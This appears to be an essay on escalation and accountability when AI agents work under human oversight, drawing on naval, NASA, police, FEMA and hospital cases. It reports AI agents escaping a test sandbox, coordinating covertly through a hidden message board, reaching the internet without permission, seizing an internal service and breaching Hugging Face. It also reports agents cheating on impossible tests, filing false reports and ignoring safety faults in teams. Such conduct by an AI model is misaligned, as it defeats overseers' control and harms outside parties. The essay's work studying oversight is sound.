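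Gomez's instructions also told the agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the channel and how much from the advice. Because the agents had the channel only on problems with faulty tests, the experiment also couldn't show how often they would report faults in sound tests, which is the first thing a firm with overloaded reviewers would want to know.

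Models also differ in how they respond to an escalation channel. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradicted the task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Letting agents flag the problem for a person, which ended the task at once, cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A firm can test whether its channel works by giving its own agents some broken tasks and counting the reports.

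### What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents were stuck. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. The company now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task, asking about it or stopping. Some agents declined to join the intrusion, but declining does not by itself warn anyone.

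People had seen signs of trouble well before. OpenAI sets out the sequence in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
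- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let the tests resume on 7 July.
- On 11 July, the agents began to break into Hugging Face's live systems.

The leaders who ran the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They treated the incident as a compromised server, which responders fix by closing the holes and rebuilding. If they had known that agents had been cooperating without permission for weeks, they would have had reason to ask why, and perhaps to keep the tests off. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but by 8 July the agents had made another.

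Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The May sighting never reached the people who needed it in July, while the June alert reached people who investigated it correctly and then decided to carry on. That decision was probably easier to make than it looks now, since suspicious network activity is more or less what a hacking test should produce.

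The response that finally stopped the agents began on 19 July, with an alert about unusual use of internal credentials. Hugging Face had announced a breach three days earlier, and OpenAI had already contacted the company, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised them. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests, told Hugging Face what it had found, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

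OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the sighting in May came about six weeks before. Better handling of what people already knew would have gained much more time than the better monitor.

### How OpenAI changed its incident response

In August, OpenAI began adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan. The protocol covers concerns from employees as well as automated monitors, which matters because the earliest signal came from employees. Severity levels determine which behaviour people must escalate and what happens next. That behaviour now includes unauthorised coordination between agents, so a team that saw a message board today would have a rule to follow.

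The protocol also specifies which teams must take part and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, and that recognising it can require specialists from several teams. In July, the security responders could see a security incident but might not have recognised an alignment problem from the same facts.

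The company is building software to end the test automatically when nobody answers a page. This gives the escalation path a safe default, but it wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when people did answer.

### The captain of the USS Fitzgerald

People don't always call the person they're supposed to, even when the rule is clear. At about 1.30 in the morning on 17 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, the ACX Crystal, off the coast of Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain was in his cabin, which the collision crushed. His standing orders required the officer in charge of the bridge to call him when another ship was going to pass too close. Several ships had been near that night, but the officer didn't call him.

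The US Navy's report on the collision, published later that year, found that the officer neither called the captain nor sounded the danger signal. The officer first confused the Crystal with another ship that would pass farther away, and recognised the danger too late. Others on the bridge, and the team below that tracked nearby ships, didn't speak up either. The Fitzgerald had nearly hit another vessel a month before, and its leaders had made no effort to find out why.

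So the order depended on a tired person correctly judging the situation they might need help with. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, the officer should call at the slightest doubt, because losing a few minutes of the captain's sleep is trivial compared with a collision. But an officer who wakes the captain for nothing may look incompetent, while one who copes alone looks capable unless something goes wrong. A reviewer deciding at three in the morning whether to page an incident commander faces the same incentives. Commanders can change these incentives a little by thanking people for false alarms and asking about close calls that nobody reported.

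### The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia

When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away and struck its left wing. Engineers couldn't tell from the launch films how bad the damage was, and wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report traced three requests for pictures, made through three different managers, none of which produced any. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on the way home on 1 February, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

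Here people at the bottom did speak up, but the organisation lost the warning on its way up. Two of the requests had led to informal contact with the Defense Department when the head of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures. Managers found nobody with a formal requirement, so they cancelled the request without talking to the engineers assessing the damage. Those engineers had sent their own request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, which made it look like a technical wish rather than an urgent need.

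One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding colleagues of NASA's safety posters, which urged staff to speak up. He never sent it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

The engineers' doubts were left out as their analysis moved up to senior managers. They had estimated the damage partly from test data on pieces of foam about 640 times smaller than the one that hit the wing. A slide gave this comparison in its last line, under a reassuring title. A manager then summarised the work for the mission management team as showing that the foam posed no danger to the flight. The board also found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring the engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineers needed the pictures to do that.

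Pictures might have made a difference, because the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

Automated layers could easily repeat this. A model that condenses a long investigation may turn "we couldn't tell whether data left the company" into "no evidence that data left the company". A firm can have its software attach the original report to every summary. It can also require anyone who closes a request for more information to tell the requester why. It could also rule that only the person who raised a warning may withdraw it, which at NASA would have forced the managers and engineers to talk at least once.

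### Checking what was thrown away

One remedy is to have someone reread a sample of the discarded alerts, though finding nothing important is only mildly reassuring. In the running example, screening discards 114 requests an hour, or about 2,700 a day. If a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing important, as many as 1% of the discarded requests, or 27 a day, could still be important, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size).

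Reviewers find more of the dangerous requests the filter missed if they read more of those that nearly triggered it. Suppose that half of the missed dangers are among the tenth of requests that came closest to the filter's threshold. A reviewer who read six requests an hour from that tenth would find one about every two and a half days, instead of every 13 days with a random sample. Part of the sample should still come from the rest, because anything dangerous there is something the filter doesn't recognise.

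People's decisions also need to be checked by sampling. In the chain of command, the five reviewers settle 108 requests an hour without telling the commander. Someone from another team could reread one in 20 of these in about 11 minutes an hour, and would soon see whether one reviewer was dismissing the kinds of requests that the others sent to the commander.

However, a random check mostly measures how often a layer is wrong, and is unlikely to catch any particular warning. A check of one in 20 closed alerts would have had a 5% chance of picking out OpenAI's decision of 27 June. Decisions to let suspicious activity continue are important enough, and probably rare enough, for a second person to review every one within hours.

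### A second route: Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021. Her parents had told staff they were worried, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff in English hospitals can ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

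NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. About a third concerned acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was rapidly getting worse:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
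| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as new drugs or a scan. So 2,504 calls, nearly one in five overall, changed the care of a deteriorating patient. Many of the others also raised real problems, including 3,340 about other clinical concerns and 3,360 about poor communication.

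The route hasn't overwhelmed the teams that answer it. In March 2026, the busiest month so far, 216 hospital sites reported a total of 1,180 calls, or about five or six each. Perhaps people use it sparingly because they are supposed to try the ward first. Trained professionals inside the hierarchy also needed a way around it: staff made 14% of all calls and 27% of the calls about deterioration.

The helpline calls also provide a check on the normal system. Hospitals already calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. From June 2025, NHS England recorded whether the last score before each call was high enough to trigger one. In 81% of the deterioration calls that had a score, it was too low, and 69% of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Patients whose scores do trigger a review have less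 need of the helpline, so the 81% can't be read as the share of all deteriorating patients that the score misses.

These figures have no comparison group. Even without the call, some wards would have acted an hour later, and a change in treatment may not improve the outcome. NHS England (2026) describes the transfers to higher levels of care as potentially life-saving, but a national evaluation of outcomes and staffing is still to come.

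Even so, adding a second route can deliver more warnings than perfecting any single stage of the normal path. If the normal path delivers 51% of warnings and a second route catches half of the rest, about 76% arrive. This works only if the second route doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first, so it has to lead to different people. A firm could let any reviewer, engineer or agent contact an on-call safety team directly, without asking the commander and without a penalty for being wrong.

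If the route is open to agents, misaligned ones could file false reports to get rid of competitors, a risk that hospitals don't face. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which agents did this. The safety team would need to verify which agent sent a report and check the facts before acting against another agent.

Firms could also copy another part of Martha's Rule, under which staff are supposed to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Where hospitals had asked before a deterioration call, the answer was the reason for the call in 24% of cases, and four in five of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Software could likewise ask every agent, at the end of a job, whether anything about the task was broken or unclear. The experiments with faulty tests suggest that many agents would have something to report. The answers could go into a daily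 summary, so that they don't add to anyone's queue.

### Required calls

The third remedy takes the decision to escalate away from the person or agent on the spot. A list of events that someone must report at once, like the one a military commander draws up, is meant to do this. But the Fitzgerald had such orders, and the officer still had to recognise the event and decide to call the captain. Where software can detect the event, it should place the call. For example, a program that tracks the distance to other ships could call the captain automatically, even when an officer might hesitate to.

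The Columbia board used the same idea when it recommended that NASA arrange for images of every shuttle flight in orbit as a standard requirement. Engineers would no longer have to ask for pictures, so no manager could turn them down.

For AI agents, unauthorised internet access is a good candidate for the list, because network software can detect it and it seldom has an innocent explanation. Listing it would have brought the late-May sighting to a senior person at OpenAI that day. Notes that agents leave for one another are harder to detect, since agents can hide them in ordinary files. A firm still needs the second route for these notes and for anything the list leaves out.

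The list also has to be short. In the running example, the commander spends 36 minutes of each hour on 12 decisions, so an 80% load limit leaves time for four three-minute calls. If the listed events occur more often than that, the commander will start to treat them as routine, as people do with permission prompts. A firm could also send the calls to a deputy, so that they aren't missed when the commander is asleep or distracted, but it must then make clear which of the two decides.

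## Can decisions be shared without losing a clear decision-maker?

When a commander shares decisions with a deputy, both may give orders, or each may leave a decision to the other. Keeping every decision with the commander avoids that confusion but makes the commander the single bottleneck again. Official reviews of human organizations have documented both problems.

### The officer with too much to do

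On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at the Manchester Arena. One police inspector, the Force Duty Officer, initially commanded the police response. The job included deciding whether to declare Operation Plato, the British plan for a terrorist attack that may still be under way. After declaring it, the officer had to define the danger zones, tell the ambulance and fire services about them, and keep reviewing both the zones and the declaration.

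Armed police reached the scene of the Manchester Arena bombing quickly and in numbers. But the inspector in charge "quickly became overburdened by the number of tasks he had to undertake", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), which reported the public inquiry's findings. He didn't declare a major incident, and other commanders in his force compounded the mistake. He did declare Operation Plato, but the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that he never told the other emergency services.

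For the first 44 minutes after the bomb exploded, only one paramedic was in the room where it went off. The police commander in that room correctly thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody outside asked him.

The overload also made it unclear who was in command. An inspector from the British Transport Police, which polices the railway station beside the arena, couldn't get through to the Force Duty Officer. This Is Lancashire reported that he therefore assumed he was "running the incident" himself. When people can't reach their commander, they are in the same position as if they had none, and one of them may take charge without telling the commander.

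The inquiry found many other failures that night, so it's hard to say how much difference a less burdened officer would have made. It concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better.

Greater Manchester Police had been warned in May 2016, when an exercise called Winchester Accord showed its Force Duty Officer becoming overwhelmed. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reported that inspectors found later that year that the force relied too heavily on this one officer, who had too many tasks and needed immediate support. The force has since admitted that it didn't act on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the burden.

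Several of the inquiry's recommendations reduce the officer's work or help with the rest. It recommended that police forces not expect the Force Duty Officer to deal with the media, and that every commander have an action card, a checklist of the role's main tasks. Removing small tasks can matter a lot. In the running example, a five-minute briefing for executives every 15 minutes would raise the commander's load from 60% to 93%.

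The inquiry also recommended a hotline to the Force Duty Officer for commanders in all three emergency services. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service says Manchester has had a dedicated line since June 2017, a month after the attack. A hotline makes the officer easier to reach, but it also adds to their overload unless somebody else answers the calls. The Gloucestershire Police and Crime Commissioner describes a plan to add a person instead, with a chief inspector on duty day and night, partly to comply with the inquiry's recommendations.

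### The secretary who had to approve every large contract

The Manchester officer was overloaded in an emergency, whereas the US Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, created a bottleneck in routine work. On 11 June 2025 she began requiring her personal approval for any contract or grant above $100,000. FEMA, which is part of the department, had until then approved even projects of more than $1 million itself and notified the department. The secretary's approval was added to FEMA's existing reviews.

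Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee later obtained FEMA's internal request list from whistleblowers. They counted 1,062 requests by 8 September. The secretary had approved about 13% of them, taking three weeks on average. That average leaves out requests that were still waiting, so the true delay was probably longer.

The list gives dates for some urgent requests. Floods in Texas on 4 July killed 138 people, and the secretary approved money for search and rescue crews on 7 July. FEMA had asked on 3 July to extend a contract for the call centres that survivors ring for help, and the secretary approved it on 10 July. Between 6 and 10 July, FEMA reportedly answered 15,000 of 55,000 calls.

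The staff's headline figure of 1,034 delayed or pending requests is less informative because it counts requests that had waited a few days together with ones that had waited since June. The staff also belong to the opposition party. But *Noem's spending rule causes delays at Homeland Security Dept* (Joselow, Berzon and Murray) also reports a backlog of "mission critical" contracts, found in the department's records.

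The department denied that the rule slowed anything. Its spokeswoman said the secretary reviewed contracts within 24 hours, and the department said "every call was responded to urgently" after the floods. In December the secretary told Congress that FEMA was deploying resources twice as fast as in the past. The department's main justification for the rule was that the secretary was "delivering accountability to the U.S. taxpayer", as it said in a report carried by the broadcaster KION.

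FEMA sent about 12 requests a day, as many as the commander in the running example handles in an hour. The secretary approved about three every two days. At that rate, approving the remaining 920 or so would have taken another 20 months. The rule also covered other agencies, and according to CBS News it brought thousands of procurement decisions into the secretary's office. A cabinet secretary has other work, so even a modest number of approvals can be too many.

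If an approval queue is slow enough, people will try to stay below the threshold or find a way to the front. The Senate staff cite reports that contracts worth $99,999 multiplied, including one for $99,999.99. They also cite a report that the secretary sped up more than $11 million to restore a pier in Florida after a major donor contacted her. AI agents may do the same by splitting a payment or marking every request as urgent.

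Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on 1 April 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, now reportedly needs top-level approval only for spending of $25 million or more, though the Immigration Policy Tracking Project says it isn't clear how widely the new threshold applies.

### Hundreds of officers and no working command

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Officers reached the classrooms within minutes but did not kill the gunman until 77 minutes after he entered. About 380 officers from 24 agencies were at the scene, according to the US Justice Department's *Critical Incident Review* (2024), but they never had a working command structure.

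The school district's plan for such an attack put the chief of its small police force in command. The review treats the chief as the commander in practice, since he was giving instructions inside the building. But he had left his radios behind, so he couldn't talk to most of the officers. He spent much of the time in a corridor, looking for keys and trying to talk to the gunman, and he later told reporters that he hadn't considered himself the commander.

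The review says that officers should have treated the gunman as an active shooter, whom police are trained to confront immediately. The chief instead treated him as a barricaded suspect, which suggests waiting. Senior officers from larger agencies arrived, but none effectively challenged this decision or took over. Many seem to have assumed somebody else was in charge.

Naming a commander in the plan was therefore not enough. The commander has to know that the plan has taken effect, and everyone else has to know who the commander is. Someone else also needs the right to take over when the commander isn't commanding.

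### Doing, deciding and answering

These cases mix up three things: doing the work, deciding what to do, and answering for the result. Suppose an agent proposes a €900 refund to a customer. The agent checks the order and, if a reviewer approves the refund, sends the money. The head of customer service answers for how the company handles refunds, including whether the reviewer had a sensible limit and enough time.

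The Manchester inspector had to make the decisions and also do much of the relaying, even though a colleague could have phoned the ambulance service. At Uvalde, the chief did work in the corridor that any officer could have done, while nobody was really making decisions for the whole operation.

The FEMA rule did not separate making decisions from being accountable for them. The secretary was already accountable to Congress for the department's spending, whether or not she approved each contract. She could have set rules and read a sample of the contracts. Reading one in 20 would have meant reading 53 over the three months, and no contract would have had to wait for her.

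Work is the easiest of these to delegate. In the running example, the commander spends three minutes on each decision. If an assistant or another AI agent takes over two of those minutes by collecting the facts, the commander's load falls from 60% to 20%, and the commander still makes every decision. But the assistant now influences what the commander sees, so the original request should stay attached.

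A commander can also delegate decisions, as long as each has one owner and a written limit. A deputy for payments might settle refunds up to €5,000, and a deputy for systems might settle everything about servers. Some cases will fall under both, such as a refund to a customer whose data has leaked. The Manchester Arena Inquiry suggests that when emergency services' responsibilities overlap in this way, they should follow the commander most directly concerned unless there is a good reason not to. Applied to a firm, this rule would let the payments deputy decide on the refund, and the systems deputy would have to give a reason to object.

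Nobody can fully delegate accountability for a decision's result. A manager who lets a reviewer approve refunds is still accountable for choosing that reviewer, setting the refund limit and checking how the arrangement works. The reviewer is also accountable to the manager, so delegation increases the number of people who are accountable.

Almost all the senior commanders at the Manchester inquiry said it wasn't their job to check that subordinates had done what they should. The inquiry found this understandable, since checking takes time and can look like distrust, but insisted that checking was necessary. It found single points of failure in at least two of the emergency services and concluded that senior officers could have quickly corrected serious omissions if they had checked as they took up their posts. At a firm with AI agents, an incoming commander might check by asking five set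 questions, such as whether anyone has told the affected customers.

### One decision-maker at a time

A backup who takes over only when the commander is away causes more confusion than a deputy who shares the work all day, because the backup has the same powers as the commander and can take over without anyone noticing.

In the design with preset limits, a reviewer had six minutes to answer a request before it went to a backup, who had the remaining four. Suppose the reviewer opens the request after five minutes and denies it after seven, just as the backup approves it. It's clearer to end the reviewer's right to approve the request at six minutes than to have the software apply whichever answer comes first, which would make the result depend on who clicked faster. The screen should show both people who now owns the request.

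When command changes hands, the incoming commander should also have to accept it explicitly. The outgoing commander's powers should end at that moment, and not before, so that an unread handover message can't leave the post empty. North West Ambulance Service had no adequate rule for this, and the inquiry recommended a policy on when someone may relieve a commander, how to do it, and how to tell the outgoing commander and everyone else.

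Uvalde shows the need for a rule that transfers command without the current commander's agreement. A firm could have command pass automatically to the deputy if the commander doesn't respond to a page within five minutes. A rule for a commander who responds but is making a serious mistake is harder to write. One option is to let the deputy and the head of the safety team remove the commander together and record their reasons. Requiring two people makes an ambitious deputy less likely to use the rule, but it also takes longer.

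Several people can have the authority to stop an agent, and only restarting it needs a single decision-maker. Two orders to stop don't conflict, and if one person says stop and another says continue, the software can halt the agent at its next safe stopping point.

### Agents also leave problems to each other

AI agents in a team can behave rather like the officers at Uvalde. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders couldn't message each other. The experiment used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

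In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

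Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how a team did on another task.

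Srinivasan and colleagues found much of the reason in the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain everything.

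The researchers then tried several remedies. In one, a coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. Averaged over the five models, the remedies raised a team's safety score by this many percentage points:

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News recommender |
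|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference to the recommender. A higher score isn't always better, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but waste a lot of money. The researchers therefore used the single agent as their standard. The best teams on the sepsis task were somewhat more cautious than the single agent.

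On sepsis, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. The manager could read the files but couldn't edit them, while the safety lead could fix a fault directly. That may explain part of the difference, though the experiment didn't test it separately.

In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the proposals' ethics score above the single agent's. All these results come from Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

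A firm whose agents work on a shared project could appoint one agent as safety lead and have a person approve the specification. The lead would do the checking and decide on ordinary repairs. The firm would still need a person to be accountable for the result, because the agent can't be.

### The person who takes the blame

Naming a person as the decision-maker can also be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At Three Mile Island, one of Elish's examples, the operators took much of the blame for misreading a control room that other people had designed.

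The Manchester inspector was in a similar position. He made serious mistakes, but his force had given one officer too much to do. According to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*, the inquiry found that by 2017 the force knew the officer in this role could be overwhelmed and had failed to take adequate steps to address it. The inquiry would have missed the force's failure if it had looked only at the inspector's decisions.

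Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, apply Elish's idea to AI agents. They quote OpenAI, which told users in its 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt it or take over. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. More reliable agents can make this worse, since people stop watching a system that nearly always works.

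In the running example, a firm might make one reviewer responsible for approving all 120 requests an hour. The reviewer would have 30 seconds for each request, but a proper review takes two minutes. If a bad payment got through, the records would show the reviewer's name, but whoever assigned the work would be mostly responsible for the mistake.

Passi and Singh recommend giving people responsibility only when they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A firm can check this before anything goes wrong by writing down what each named person can see, what they can stop, and how many minutes they have to act. If that isn't enough time, the person should have the authority to slow the agents down. This would probably do more to prevent a crumple zone than a promise not to blame anyone.

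They also want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility. This could easily diffuse responsibility, as Srinivasan and colleagues saw among agents, with each side blaming the other. It is safer to divide responsibility by decision. The builder would answer for whether the stop button works, the organisation using the agent for whether a reviewer had time to press it, and the reviewer for what they did once they saw the problem.

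### What the company answers for

Courts have so far been reluctant to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. In *Mobley v Workday*, also from 2024, an American court allowed a claim to proceed against a company that sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent. Both the company that builds an AI system and the company that uses it may therefore have to answer for what it does.

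Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't excuse itself by saying an agent acted unpredictably. Agents have exceeded their instructions often enough for companies to foresee that kind of harm, even if nobody could foresee the exact act. In their view, a responsible director could not approve an agent unless its authority was limited and revocable. They draw mostly on older cases about ordinary negligence, so courts still have to decide how far the argument applies to agents.

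One coming test is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the breach of Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think investigators should start with such management decisions, including those to continue the tests in June and resume them in July. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company's defence by presenting the breach as new and unforeseeable. OpenAI was also slow to shut down the research models. It confirmed on 20 July that its own models were involved, but took until 23 July to shut them down and found a last copy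 still running on 29 July.

They are probably right that the company's decisions matter most for liability. Investigators still need to know why the agents behaved as they did, because that helps show which safeguards were missing. The nine days also show that somebody has to confirm an order to stop has taken effect everywhere.

Holding the company liable gives it a reason to design its escalation path well, but a reviewer working at night still needs to know whom to call. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, addresses internal oversight somewhat more directly. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The reported terms don't specify who decides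 when a safety team wants to stop a model and the people developing it want to continue.

OpenAI faces this question after dismissing three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, a safety team that can only advise depends on someone else's willingness to act. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could require each company to name the person who can pause a model and a deputy for when that person can't be reached.
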